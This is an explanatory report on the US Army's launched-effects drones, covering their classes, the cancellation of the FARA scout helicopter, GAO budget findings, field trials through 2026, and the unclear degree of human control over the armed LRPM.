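# The US Army's launched effects: small autonomous drones fired from helicopters and from the ground

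## What launched effects are and how a mission with them works

Launched effects are small, cheap drones that the US Army fires from helicopters, vehicles or ground launchers to find, jam, deceive or strike targets ahead of its forces. In military usage an "effect" is whatever a device does to an enemy, so the word covers a false radar signal as well as an explosion. The Army called the drones air-launched effects until it added ground-launched versions.

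The Army wants launched effects because scouting by helicopter has become dangerous. A crew has to come close enough to see the enemy, and an air defense battery may shoot the helicopter down before it gets there. When the Army asked industry for ideas in August 2020, it described "networked and mobile air defense systems with extended ranges" that would deny its forces freedom of maneuver, according to TWZ's *The Army Has Unveiled Its Plan for Swarms of Electronic Warfare Enabled*. In a solicitation a year later, reprinted in SAM Daily's *Air Launched Effects Configurations, Trades, and Analyses* (2021), the Army said its aircraft lacked adequate means to find and attack such threats from a safe distance. Its solution was to send ahead drones that a commander could accept losing. Crewed aircraft would stay beyond the reach of enemy sensors and weapons, according to the U.S. Army's *Air Launched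 Effects (ALE)* (2020).

### Definition, classes and aircraft

The Army's formal definition of launched effects has hardly changed since 2020. It describes a "family of systems", each with an air vehicle, a payload, mission software and support equipment, that can work alone or in a team, autonomously or semi-autonomously. *Future Vertical Lift*, a March 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines them more plainly as multi-mission uncrewed aircraft that larger Army aircraft or troops on the ground can launch.

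Army documents also describe the drones as "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. Marino (2026), in *Launched Effects Program Accelerates Battlefield Reach*, defines the word as "low-cost, reusable, semi-expendable". Some of the unarmed aircraft can land on their bellies and fly again, but the armed ones do not return.

Launched effects differ mostly in their payloads. The Army's *Request for Information (RFI) for Launched Effects (LE) Payloads* (2025) listed the kinds it wanted apart from warheads. The sensors were daylight and infrared cameras, receivers that pick up enemy radio and radar signals, imaging radar and microphones. The Army also wanted jammers, decoys that imitate an aircraft or a command post, devices to protect friendly units against drone swarms, and cargo that a launched effect could drop, including ground sensors and smaller drones.

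The size classes have changed since 2020, when the Army planned a small and a large class. According to TWZ, the small class would weigh under 100 pounds (45 kg) and cover at least 100 km at 30 knots, while the large class would weigh up to 225 pounds (102 kg) and reach 350 km, with a goal of 650 km. TWZ gives a minimum flying time of 30 minutes for both, but covering 100 km at 30 knots takes nearly two hours, so the 30 minutes cannot be the whole flight and is presumably time over the target area.

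The Army now sorts launched effects into short, medium and long range. For a short-range demonstration, it chose AEVEX Aerospace's Atlas, Anduril Industries' Altius-600 and Raytheon's Coyote Block 3 (U.S. Army, 2025). It has since picked Atlas for fielding, and Coyote's prospects depend on whether Raytheon can correct "deficiencies" (Roaten, *US Army to assess RTX Coyote launched effect 'deficiencies'*). The medium-range aircraft is Anduril's larger Altius-700, which an Apache attack helicopter launched in February 2026 (Daniels, *Apache Helicopter Integrates Launched Effects in Rapid Six-Month Development Effort*, 2026). In March 2026, the Army named AEVEX, Griffon and Dragoon as its first suppliers for the long-range class (U.S. Army, *Army Accelerates Long Range Launched Effects*, 2026).

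Most published performance figures come from the makers. AEVEX's *Atlas* (2025) gives figures for one aircraft, and Raytheon's *Highly configurable, beyond-line-of-sight launched effects* gives them for another. The Altius figures below come from *Anduril ALTIUS* (Parsch, 2024), an entry in a directory of American missiles, and *The U.S. Army's PAE Fires Demonstrates Autonomy* (Ames, 2026), an Army article on the Long-Range Precision Munition (LRPM), the armed member of the family.

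| Aircraft | Role | Range | Endurance | Cruising speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Short range | 130 km | 70+ min | 65 knots (120 km/h) | AEVEX |
| Coyote LE SR | Short range | 160+ km | 90 min | 60 knots (111 km/h) | Raytheon |
| Altius-600 | Short range | 440 km | 4 h | Figures conflict | Parsch |
| LRPM (Altius-700 airframe) | Armed | Over 290 km | Not given | Not given | Ames |
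| Altius-700M | Anduril's own armed version | Up to 160 km | 75 min | Not given | Parsch |

The last two rows give different ranges for an armed Altius-700, but they may not describe the same weapon. Anduril's 700M carries a 15 kg anti-armor warhead, whereas the LRPM combines the Altius-700 with a government-designed payload. A lighter payload could explain the LRPM's longer range, but this is a guess because Ames doesn't give the payload's weight. The Army's figure of more than 290 km is the one to use for the LRPM.

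The class names also don't reliably indicate how far an aircraft can fly. The Altius-600 competed as a short-range system with a published range of 440 km. In an August 2025 solicitation, the Army asked only that a drone be able to stay on station 40 km from its launch point, according to Rosenberg's *US Army seeking launched effects for rapid adoption*.

### Where the program came from and who owns it

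Launched effects began as an accessory to new helicopters. In August 2020 the Army awarded ten projects for air vehicles, mission systems and payloads. The U.S. Army's *Army awards Air Launched Effects agreements in support of Future Vertical Lift* (2020) names the two offices behind them as the drone project office within Program Executive Office Aviation, which buys the Army's aircraft, and the Future Vertical Lift team at Army Futures Command, which was working on the next generation of helicopters. According to Marino, the Army approved the first requirements in 2020 and began the program in 2021.

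The Army first planned to launch the drones from FARA, a crewed armed scout helicopter. After announcing FARA's cancellation in February 2024, it gave priority to launching from the ground, which officials told GAO would bring the drones into service sooner. *Lockheed, Northrop win US Army contract for spy gear on launched drones* (Demarest, 2023) had already described the air and ground efforts as no longer separate.

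The Army has since renamed the offices involved. In an April 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to streamline its structure and reform how it buys weapons (Congressional Research Service, *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals*, 2026). Army articles from 2026 place the Launched Effects Product Office under Capability Program Executive Aviation, which reports to a portfolio executive for "Maneuver Air". The LRPM belongs to a different portfolio, Fires, which also covers artillery and missiles. The Army's Aviation & Missile Center leads work on the launcher. Futures and Concepts Command, which took part in the Apache launch, became Futures and Autonomous Systems Command in October 2026 (Sampson, *LaNeve to industry*, 2026).

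As a result, the drone that finds a target and the drone that strikes it can belong to different organizations within the Army, and someone has to make the two work together.

### A mission, step by step

Project Convergence is the Army's series of large field experiments. *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper* (Ballew, 2026) describes a team of three drones at PC-C6, the sixth "Capstone" event in the series, held at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Two of the drones carried infrared sensors, and the third was an LRPM.

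A helicopter mission starts well short of the enemy. The pilot flies low behind terrain to stay hidden, moves forward to launch the drone, and then withdraws. The drone leaves its tube, unfolds its wings and flies toward the search area.

There the two scouts carry out four tasks that the Army abbreviates as DILR: detect, identify, locate and report. Detecting means noticing that something is there, such as a patch of heat on a hillside. The drone or a person then identifies it by working out whether it is, say, a missile launcher or a farm truck. Locating it means fixing its coordinates precisely enough for a weapon to use. The scouts then report over a data link. In its 2020 request, the Army specified links that would resist jamming and be hard for an enemy to notice.

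The drone sends the coordinates through the Army's tactical network to a headquarters. At PC-C6, medium-range drones sent coordinates as far back as the corps, the level of command above a division, and commanders used the data to decide whether to attack. The LRPM then made the strike. A drone still in the area can check the damage afterwards, which the Army also lists as a job for launched effects.

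The weak point in this sequence is time, because drones of this size are slow. Atlas takes 50 minutes to fly 100 km at its cruising speed of 65 knots, and Coyote takes 54 minutes at 60 knots. If the armed drone takes off only when the report comes in and has 100 km to fly, the report will be about 50 minutes old when the drone arrives, plus the time the headquarters took to decide. A vehicle driving at 30 km/h could be 25 km away by then. The Army's articles give no speed for the LRPM, but the figures for Anduril's 700M (160 km in 75 minutes) imply about 128 km/h, which would save only three minutes compared with Atlas at cruising speed. Atlas can also dash at 87 knots, which would cut the flight to 37 minutes if it could hold that speed the whole way.

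Could the scouts simply keep watching? It depends on the scout. An Atlas that has flown 100 km has used 50 of its roughly 70 minutes, and the armed drone needs another 50 to arrive. The Altius-600 would do much better. Its range and endurance imply a speed of about 110 km/h, which would leave it some three hours over the target. (Parsch lists a cruising speed of 60 km/h, but at that speed the aircraft would cover only 240 km in four hours, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

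Otherwise the Army can send the armed drone out with the scout drones, so that it is already nearby when they find a target, or rely on the armed drone to find the target again itself. The first option requires drones that can coordinate with one another, and the second requires an armed drone that can recognize the target.

### One launcher and one set of controls

The Army's launcher for these drones is the Launched Effects Dispenser for Ground and Rotorcraft (LEDGR), which it intends to use on both helicopters and ground vehicles. *New capability gives Apache ability to control complex unmanned systems* (Skelley, 2026) reports that the government developed LEDGR, that test crews have flown it on the Apache, and that engineers were fitting it to the Black Hawk transport helicopter. A companion system, Uncrewed Vehicle Control (UVC), lets an aircrew direct different drones without new cockpit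 hardware for each.

One reason for a common interface is that it reduces integration work. If the Army wanted four kinds of drone to work from three kinds of carrier, and each pairing needed its own launch tube, wiring and controls, engineers would have twelve integration jobs. If every drone and carrier met one standard, they would have seven, and a fifth drone would add one job instead of three. That difference matters a good deal because the Army plans to keep replacing its drones.

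Common control software should also let a soldier switch between the Army's robots and drones without learning a new system, according to an official quoted by DefenseScoop. The U.S. Army's *Soldiers test launched effects prototypes* describes soldiers trying launched-effects controls in a cockpit simulator. Engineers could build some of the soldiers' suggestions on the spot because the government owned the software.

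The Army holds the data rights to LEDGR, so it can share the technology with several manufacturers. In Breaking Defense's *Army development shop testing launcher for small drones* (2025), officials described the same approach for a universal launcher. The Army would prove the design, own the technical drawings, and then let companies compete to produce it.

The controls rely on agreed message formats. The U.S. Army (2026) publishes profiles that specify how a drone receives commands, how it sends back video or radar data, and how one operator hands it over to another. The newest set covers collaborative behavior and a more robust handover process that allows one-to-many control, in which one operator directs several drones by giving them tasks. Drones may not follow the published profiles, so the Army also supplies software that lets makers test their products before delivery.

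### Four things called autonomy

Army articles use "autonomous" for at least four different abilities. A drone can have one without the others, and they carry very different risks.

The simplest form of autonomy is flying a route. The August 2025 solicitation was for drones that could avoid colliding with one another and complete a mission without an operator's help, while still accepting a new task on command. An aircraft can do all of this without identifying anything on the ground.

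Software recognizes targets by interpreting what the sensors pick up. The Army's 2020 request called for machine-learning algorithms to flag potential targets in camera images. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* describes a related trial with small infantry drones, which are not launched effects. The drone searched an area and sent back what it had detected, and a squad leader valued being able to choose which detection to put forward for attack. If the software misidentifies a truck as a launcher, even perfect coordinates will send the weapon to the wrong vehicle.

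Several launched effects can also work as a group, which the Army calls a "wolfpack," sharing data and splitting up a mission. Ames says the LRPM can coordinate simultaneous strikes on one or more targets, a capability that soldiers tried in Morocco in May 2026. Such software assigns where and when each drone goes, whether or not a person has already approved the targets.

The Army's wording is vaguest about the decision to strike, which is what most people have in mind when they worry about autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human *in* the loop waits for a person's approval, while one with a human *on* the loop can act without waiting, though a person supervises and can intervene. The 2025 payload request promised "scalable autonomy" with varying levels of human-in-the-loop control. Ames calls the LRPM "semi-autonomous (optionally human-on-the-loop)", which leaves unclear whether the alternative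 to supervision is tighter control or none. Supervision also needs a working data link, perhaps over hundreds of kilometers and despite enemy jamming, and Ames does not explain what an LRPM does if that link fails on the way to its target.

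## Should drones replace the crewed scout helicopter? Three views

The Army tried for two decades to buy a new scout helicopter, and failed, before it turned to drones for the job. Its old scout was the OH-58D Kiowa Warrior, a light armed helicopter that flew ahead of other forces to find the enemy, report back and attack if needed. The Army decided to retire the Kiowa in 2013 because it could not afford to maintain, upgrade or replace it, according to the U.S. Army's *Armed Aerial Scout still valid requirement, Army says*. Instead it paired Apache attack helicopters with drones. Gen. Wally Rugen, who later ran the Future Vertical Lift effort, called this "a suboptimal solution" in the U.S. Army's *Army could select new future attack reconnaissance aircraft by 2020*. He said the Army had done it for budget reasons and that the Apache was not an armed reconnaissance helicopter.

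By the time FARA began, the Army had failed three times to replace the Kiowa, according to Defense News' *US Army has flexibility in its path to a future attack recon*. It dropped the RAH-66 Comanche, a stealth helicopter, in February 2004 and the ARH-70A Arapaho in 2008. The third failure was presumably the Armed Aerial Scout, which the Army decided it could not afford when it gave up the Kiowa.

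### FARA, 2018 to 2024

The Army published a draft solicitation for FARA on June 22, 2018. It wanted an optionally piloted aircraft for armed reconnaissance, light attack and security (screening a force so that it has warning of an attack and time to react), according to DefenseMirror's *US Army Issues RFP for Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft Prototype* (2018). The Army also wanted the aircraft to be small enough to hide in radar clutter and fly between the buildings of very large cities. Five companies competed, and in 2020 the Army chose two to build prototypes, Bell with the 360 Invictus and Sikorsky with the Raider X.

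Rugen told Breaking Defense (2019) that the Apache was the world's best attack helicopter, "but FARA is going to be the greatest armed reconnaissance helicopter." He aimed to start production of the winning design by 2028. The Army expected to have the aircraft in service by 2030 and then use it to replace about half of its Apaches.

The Army had planned first flights for the last three months of 2022, according to TWZ's *Army Lays Out Plans For Pilot-Optional ‘Knife Fighter’ Attack Reconnaissance Rotorcraft* (2018). Neither prototype had flown by February 2024, partly because General Electric did not deliver the new engine both needed until late 2023. According to Shephard's *Bell expresses confidence in US Army FARA process at Paris Air Show* (2023), a House subcommittee demanded in June 2023 that the Army complete a thorough analysis of alternatives, a formal comparison of the ways to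 meet a military need, before the program went further.

On February 8, 2024, the Army announced that it would end FARA, its planned scout helicopter, after finishing that year's prototype work. It had spent about $2.6 billion on the program. In the same announcement, *Army announces Aviation Investment Rebalance* (2024), it said it would also phase out the Shadow, the drone that had been paired with the Apache as a stopgap scout team since the Kiowa's retirement.

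### The case for drones and satellites

Gen. Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, justified the decision in the Army's announcement by saying the war in Ukraine had shown that "aerial reconnaissance has fundamentally changed". He said sensors and weapons on drones and in space had become "more ubiquitous, further reaching, and more inexpensive than ever before."

The case for replacing the crewed scout helicopter is that it is worth its cost only if it can put sensors and weapons where nothing cheaper can. If a drone or satellite can observe the same hillside, the Army is paying for a helicopter and risking its crew to get a picture it could have had anyway. The Army also argued that a crewed helicopter could no longer survive against an enemy with modern air defenses. Its leaders concluded that existing aircraft, drones and satellites together could provide what the Future Attack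 Reconnaissance Aircraft (FARA) offered "more affordably and effectively".

Breaking Defense's *Army cancels FARA helicopter program, makes other cuts in major aviation shakeup* quotes Gen. James Rainey, who led Army Futures Command, telling reporters that the need for reconnaissance and security was "not going anywhere". He said that how to do it and how much risk to accept had changed. The Army would not start another crewed replacement for the Kiowa, and would put money into drones to do the armed scout's work. But Rainey did not foresee an Army without pilots, and thought the advantage would go to whoever combined people and machines best.

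The U.S. Army's *Tactical Reconnaissance Strike in Ukraine* describes a Russian assault on a Ukrainian brigade whose tank crews were dug in two kilometers away and couldn't see the attackers. The brigade commander could see them from a command post behind the lines because drones were flying overhead. He picked out a Russian tank with breaching equipment on his tablet and ordered a missile strike. The missile damaged the tank and knocked it off course, and the tank then hit a mine.

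This is good evidence that drones can find targets and help a commander choose which to hit first, without a helicopter crew going near the fighting. But the brigade was defending its own ground against an enemy it expected, and its drones had only a short way to fly. FARA was meant to look for air defenses deep in enemy territory. Two months after the cancellation, Rugen similarly complained that people were mistaking drone exchanges at "less-than-mortar-round range" for something decisive. Launched effects fly much farther than that, so his remark doesn't count against them directly, but it does mean the Army can't simply apply the results from Ukraine's front line to a mission 100 km beyond it.

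George argues that air defenses have made scouting by helicopter too dangerous and that drones can do the scouting instead. These claims need separate evidence. The first could be true and the second false, in which case nobody would be doing the job well.

### The case that the Army has left a gap

Several senior officers raised that possibility in April 2024 at the Army Aviation Association of America's annual conference in Denver. C4ISRNet's *Army officials question plan for future attack reconnaissance* (2024) reports their speeches at length.

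The Army canceled FARA but is still developing the Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft (FLRAA), a faster aircraft for carrying troops. FARA would have found and destroyed the air defenses in FLRAA's way. Gen. Laura Richardson, an Army aviator who then led US Southern Command, asked about that role, "What is going to meet that requirement?"

She supported more spending on launched effects, which she called "absolutely necessary" but possibly not sufficient. She thought drones lacked situational understanding, curiosity and agility. She seems to have meant, for example, that a crew noticing fresh vehicle tracks leading into a wood may follow them without being told to look there, while a drone with orders to search the next valley may record the tracks and fly on.

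Maj. Gen. Mac McCurry, who commanded the Army Aviation Center of Excellence, said that seeing and watching something was "a component of reconnaissance, but not sufficient to perform the whole thing." He said autonomy still had to improve before drones could carry out a complete reconnaissance and security mission, and that the Army was investing in that. A clear picture helps a screening force, for instance, but the force must still judge whether the vehicles in front of it are the main attack or a feint, and whether to fight or fall back.

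The officers also complained about money. The Army had said that the Apache would scout when necessary, but Rugen, by then director of Army aviation on the headquarters staff, pointed out that the five-year budget did not fund replacements for 16 Apaches damaged in crashes. Three squadrons of older D-model Apaches also needed modernizing. The Army could not afford to speed up FTUAS either, the larger reconnaissance drone that would replace the Shadow.

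Rep. Rob Wittman, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Army aviation, had asked for much the same information on the day of the cancellation. He called for "serious scrutiny", planned a hearing, and wanted to know how the Army would handle attack and reconnaissance without FARA and how the analysis of alternatives had shaped the decision. The Army had only just completed that analysis, which Wittman and others in Congress thought it should have done earlier.

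Richardson and Rugen had reasons to dislike the decision. Both were speaking to Army aviators, and Rugen had run the effort that produced FARA. But the auditors' findings below largely support their claims about the budget. Their claims about what drones can't do are harder to assess. They date from spring 2024, and developers have had more than two years since then to improve the software.

### The case for helicopters that carry drones

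Rugen told the Denver conference that the Army needed drones for armed reconnaissance, but that "we need them to team with our crewed aviation to be decisive." He wanted wolfpacks of drones that could hunt important targets, with crewed aircraft nearby. FARA would have worked this way, and the Army can still apply the idea with the helicopters it already has.

The Army has moved in this direction. Officials told GAO that future work on air-launched drones would focus on the Black Hawk transport helicopter, and possibly other aircraft, and that new Black Hawks might also get better reconnaissance equipment. *Fighting for Information*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the broader recommendation that the Army rethink armed reconnaissance around teams of crewed and uncrewed systems, and work out how it wants to fight before it reorganizes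 its units.

The main advantage of launching drones from a helicopter is reach, although a launcher on the ground is cheaper and puts no aircrew in danger. Suppose a target is 150 km from an Army base. Atlas, one of the short-range drones, has a range of 130 km and could not reach the target from a launcher at the base. A helicopter flying at 250 km/h could carry it the first 100 km in 24 minutes. The drone would then fly the last 50 km in 25 minutes and have about 45 minutes left to search. A truck could also carry a launcher forward, but only over passable ground in friendly hands. A crew in the air can also redirect the drones when something unexpected turns up, which partly answers Richardson's objection.

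The companies that build the helicopters like this arrangement. They may be right, but they stand to profit from it, so their support is not independent evidence. Boeing, which makes the Apache, used the Denver conference to show how the helicopter could deploy launched effects. One of its vice presidents said that senior Army leaders were calling the Apache "the attack reconnaissance helicopter for the future". Sikorsky, which lost its chance to build FARA, has promoted its Black Hawk as a carrier for drones, and each new job for the Black Hawk gives the Army another reason to keep buying it.

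The plan also has practical difficulties. The Apache and the Black Hawk are not the small, radar-evading aircraft that the Army said in 2018 it needed, so the plan works only if the drones fly far enough for their carriers to stay out of danger. A Black Hawk launching drones may not be available to move troops. Rugen also warned that it would be a challenge to fit the existing fleet with the common electronic architecture that the helicopters need to work with the drones.

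### What GAO found about the reasons

GAO's March 2026 audit gave the Army's reasons for canceling FARA in a different order from George's. Officials said the primary reason was long-term affordability. Buying FARA and FLRAA at the same time would have used up nearly the whole Army aviation budget, stretched out the delivery of both aircraft, and left the Army paying more to maintain its old ones. The Army puts the total cost of FLRAA alone at about $100 billion.

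Army leaders had acknowledged the budget problem in 2024. The announcement mentioned a "resource constrained environment", and Rainey told reporters that the need to free up billions for drones was a prime factor. Doug Bush, then the Army's head of acquisition, said that runaway costs weren't to blame. This is consistent with what officials told GAO, because a program can stay within its budget and still cost too much to run alongside another one.

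Officials told GAO that FARA would have been only "marginally better" at reconnaissance and surveillance than other systems then in development, and at a much higher cost. Army documents indicated that FARA might have struggled to complete its missions. Research on the war in Ukraine suggested that drones could perform parts of FARA's mission.

The judgment that FARA was only marginally better is the most important of these for the dispute, but it covers only reconnaissance and surveillance. It leaves out attack and security, the two other jobs in the 2018 solicitation, and GAO concluded that the Army might have less capability than planned for crewed reconnaissance and attack. The comparison was also with systems that the Army had not yet finished. GAO doesn't name them, but FTUAS was an obvious candidate, and the Army ended that program in 2025. If the alternatives arrive late or not at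 all, FARA's advantage would be large rather than marginal.

The cancellation is therefore also weak evidence for the Army's claims about drones. The Army could not afford both aircraft, so it had a strong reason to drop one whatever had happened in Ukraine. George may well have been right about the future of scouting, but the Army did not have to prove that before it cancelled the helicopter. A small group of senior leaders made the decision and kept it closely held while they prepared the budget, which Defense Department officials told GAO was not unusual.

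Canceling FARA also delayed the first air-launched drones, because the helicopter was to have carried them.

### Where the $7.3 billion went

The restructuring let the Army move about $7.3 billion in its plans for fiscal years 2025 through 2029. Of this, $4.4 billion came from ending FARA and $2.2 billion from delaying the Improved Turbine Engine, the new engine that was also going to power the Apache and the Black Hawk. Another $0.69 billion came from canceling an upgrade program for older Black Hawks. GAO traced the money to these uses:

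| Use | Amount ($ billion) | Share of $7.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| New UH-60M Black Hawks | 2.47 | 34% |
| CH-47 Block II Chinook cargo helicopters | 2.00 | 27% |
| Priorities of the Office of the Secretary of Defense | 1.30 | 18% |
| Army barracks | 0.98 | 13% |
| FTUAS development | 0.30 | 4% |
| Black Hawk improvements | 0.19 | 3% |
| Total | 7.24 | 99% |

The Apache also received a small amount for maintenance, for which GAO gives no figure. That and rounding probably account for the missing 1%.

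Almost two-thirds of the money went to crewed transport and cargo helicopters. FTUAS was the only drone program with its own line, and it received about $1 for every $15 or $16 that went to Black Hawks and Chinooks. Launched effects had no line, although the Army had promised in February 2024 to increase its investment in them.

The Army may still have kept that promise. GAO traced only the money that the restructuring freed, and launched effects could have received more from elsewhere in the budget. Drones also cost far less than helicopters, so a small sum buys more of them. But the Army spent most of the savings from giving up the scout helicopter on other helicopters rather than drones, partly because it feared that the Black Hawk and Chinook production lines would otherwise decline and close.

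The $2.2 billion from the engine also comes from a postponement, which is a drawback for anyone who wants existing helicopters to carry the drones. Production of the engine has slipped three years, to the third quarter of fiscal 2029. That delays the extra speed, range and endurance the engine is meant to give the Black Hawk and the Apache. The Apache will get the engine later than the Black Hawk, because the Army now plans to finish fitting and testing it on the Black Hawk first.

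### What divides the three views

The Army's doctrine leans toward drones but does not rule out a crewed scout. Under its 2025 field manual, units should make first contact with the enemy using sensors, uncrewed systems or the smallest possible element, according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’*. A helicopter crew could count as the smallest possible element.

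In October 2026 Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the vice chief of staff, issued new guidance, *How the Army Fights* (U.S. Army, 2026). The 46-page guide covers the operational and strategic levels of war (Peck, 2026, *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure*), so it is not the natural place to assign scouting to a particular aircraft. Its opening chapter describes a battlefield on which "persistent observation makes concealment and surprise increasingly difficult", which is close to George's reasoning. It also calls for autonomous systems to "reach formations at scale", with command and supply arrangements that keep pace. In the foreword, however, LaNeve writes that soldiers remain the Army's "decisive advantage", much as Richardson had called crewed aircraft its "asymmetric advantage".

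George, Richardson and Rugen agreed that the Army needs reconnaissance and more drones. They disagreed largely about two questions of fact. The first is whether launched effects can do the scout's work, including the parts that call for judgment, when an enemy is jamming their links and shooting at them. If they can do it only with close direction from people, the case for keeping a helicopter crew nearby is much stronger. The second is whether enough drones will reach units in time, since a division without them will still have the gap Richardson described, however good the drones are.

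## What the trials show about autonomy and human control

Six years of Army trials, up to December 2026, show that one person can direct several launched effects at once and that an armed one can strike a target on a test range. The Army has published much less about how the drones perform when an enemy jams, deceives or shoots at them. It has also not made clear to what extent the armed drone is allowed to choose its own target.

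### Unarmed drones, 2020 to 2025

At the first Project Convergence, in September 2020, the Army loaded a launched effect onto a UH-60L, an older model of the Black Hawk, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The evidence is a photograph in U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Longer distances, remote teamwork to drive Project Convergence 21* (2021). Its caption doesn't include the number of drones or a result.

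For Project Convergence 2021 the Army returned to Yuma with a Black Hawk that stood in for FARA and carried a prototype of FARA's launcher. Everstine's *U.S. Army Setting Requirements For FARA Using UH-60 As Surrogate* reported "dozens of firsts" over several weeks. The Army used these flights to decide what FARA should be able to do, so they tell us more about the helicopter and its launcher than about the drones' autonomy.

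The Army tried larger groups of drones at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, during the Experimental Demonstration Gateway Exercises (EDGE). For the 2022 exercise, it planned a swarm of up to 30 Altius-600s and Coyotes, according to The War Zone's *Army To Test Its Biggest Interactive Drone Swarm Ever Over Utah* (2022). It actually flew 28 drones, all Altius-600s, in four waves of seven. It launched some from aircraft and others from trucks standing in for helicopters.

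The drones flew ahead of a simulated helicopter assault to look for enemy positions near the landing zone. They sent their findings to a crewed Black Hawk, troops on the ground and the next wave, according to The War Zone's *28-Drone Swarm Just Led The Way For A Simulated Air Assault Mission* (2022). All the kills were simulated. In an earlier experiment, the Army had used a "bee swarm", a mass of drones with one collective task. This time it gave groups of drones separate jobs, such as hunting or assessing damage, and called these groups "wolf packs", according to FLYING's *Army Drone Test Evolves from ‘Bee Swarms’ to ‘Wolf Packs’*.

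One operator controlled the drones, work that the Army's Aviation & Missile Center said would have taken three or four people a year before. But the operator may never have controlled 28 drones at once. When The War Zone asked about problems, a spokesperson replied that the team had made adjustments to "eventually launch and execute a seven-ship wave", which suggests that even seven drones at once were difficult. The spokesperson did not say what had gone wrong, and the article gives no figures for drones lost, targets missed or false detections.

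Marino lists two further trials, at Yuma in March 2023 and in Georgia in July 2024, but gives no results. The next trial Marino describes took place at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington, in August 2025. Soldiers of the 5th Battalion, 20th Infantry Regiment learned to operate and maintain three short-range drones, Atlas, the Altius-600 and Coyote. According to Marino, this was the first time operational units had used launched effects in a realistic field environment.

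Soldiers found the training easy to follow. One sergeant called the drones "game-changers" for reconnaissance, though he belonged to the 3rd Infantry Division and may have been talking about a different trial. Marino does not report how many flights the battalion made, how many drones failed, or how many targets they found. The trial shows that infantry soldiers can learn to use the equipment, which matters for a drone meant for every division, but not how well they would scout with it.

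### The armed drone, 2024 to 2026

Anduril tested its armed Altius-700M at Dugway in 2024 and announced six direct hits in six missions, according to Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm of Altius-700* (2026). One target was a mock-up of an anti-aircraft missile system. The hit rate is the manufacturer's own figure, and it can't be assumed to apply to the LRPM, which may not be the same weapon.

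The Army fired five LRPMs near Tan-Tan, Morocco, during the African Lion exercise in May 2026. It launched two on May 2 and three on May 4, each group for a simultaneous strike. Ames says they have "mission execution autonomy" and reports that an "operational Army user" employed all five and that one operator controlled several in flight.

*US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence* (Roaten, 2026) reports that program staff launched the weapons from the ground and handed them to soldiers only for the terminal phase, the last part of the attack. One munition flew a 250 km loitering pattern. Ames quotes an unnamed user who praised the LRPM's "accurate and reliable performance", but neither Ames nor Roaten reports how many of the five hit or who chose the targets.

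In June, Army Black Hawk crews launched and controlled "multiple" medium-range drones over three days at Fort A.P. Hill, Virginia. U.S. Army's *Army conducts successful Launched Effects-Medium Range flight test on Black Hawk* (2026) does not give the number. It quotes Rodney Davis, an Army aviation official, calling the launch of several drones from a single H-60M Black Hawk "a first for an Army rotary-wing platform".

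This may be true in a narrow sense. The H-60M is a newer Black Hawk than the UH-60L used in 2020, and it is unclear from the accounts of Yuma and Dugway whether any one helicopter released several drones. But the Army had been putting launched effects on Black Hawks for nearly six years, and an Apache had launched an Altius-700 earlier in 2026. The number of drones per helicopter was the new element, so it is odd that the Army did not give that number.

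PC-C6, at Fort Irwin in July, was the most ambitious setting so far. About 10,000 people tried out more than 90 technologies and ideas, and the 4th Infantry Division fought exercises against an opposing force, according to *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* (Borgeson, 2026). Two infrared scouts found a target there and an LRPM struck it. In a separate demonstration, a crewed aircraft launched an LRPM that, in Ballew's words, "independently identified" its target and destroyed it. Roaten had reported in May that only the pilot, contractors and program staff would carry out the live fire, because the technology was new and risky. If the Army kept to that plan, the shots showed how the weapon performed but not how ordinary units would use it.

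Anduril then released a video and said that several Altius-700s had autonomously detected targets, shared data with one another and attacked. The Aviationist's *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril’s Altius-700* (2026) points out that the footage shows one of them hitting what looks like an armored vehicle, and that the Army has not named every drone it used. The video is good evidence of a hit, but poor evidence of autonomy because a viewer can't tell whether software or a person picked the vehicle.

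### What nine shots can prove

Roaten counts the African Lion shots as the fifth to ninth test launches of the LRPM. Neither Roaten nor the Army's articles give a hit rate for the nine launches. Even if all nine succeeded, they would be too few to rule out a substantial failure rate.

If the shots are independent and each fails with the same probability *p*, the chance of nine successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 28%. Nine successes in nine shots therefore put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 28%, with 95% confidence. A single failure among the nine would raise that limit to about 43%. Anduril's six hits in six shots, taken alone, give a limit of 39%.

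The Army would need 29 successes in a row to show that the failure rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%. The LRPM may be very reliable, but there have been too few shots to infer its reliability in combat. Early test shots mostly serve to find faults, and weapons like this cost money to fire.

The assumptions are also doubtful, because results from one trial may not carry over to the other. At African Lion a pneumatic launcher on the ground threw the weapons into the air, whereas at PC-C6 a rocket was to boost them out of a tube on a helicopter. The PC-C6 weapons were also the first from the production line.

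Software failures are less likely to be independent of one another than fuze or engine failures, because every LRPM with the same target-recognition program has the same weaknesses. If the program mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher only when there is snow on the ground, nine shots in the desert will not reveal the error, which could then occur repeatedly in a northern winter.

### Jamming, air defenses, decoys and mistaken identity

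The Army's descriptions of several trials imply that the drones faced opposition. At EDGE 22 a spokesperson said the software allowed drones to cooperate "even in degraded environments". After the June test Davis said the Army had confirmed "resilient" command and control at extended ranges. Ballew describes the airspace at PC-C6 as "contested". These are the Army's answers to doubts about jamming, and they may be justified, but none includes how strong any jamming was, how long a drone went without its link, or what it did during that time.

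The Army says it can accept losing drones to air defenses. Ballew argues that cheap drones working as a wolfpack can overwhelm an enemy's defenses, and the arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose a mission needs two scouts and one armed drone, and each has a 70% chance of surviving. All three will get through only about 34% of the time. If the Army sends a spare for each, the chance that enough will get through rises to about 75%, but the mission then uses twice as many drones. The benefit depends on the survival rate, which the Army's articles do not give. Borgeson describes the opposing force at PC-C6 as "world-class" but does not report whether it engaged the launched effects.

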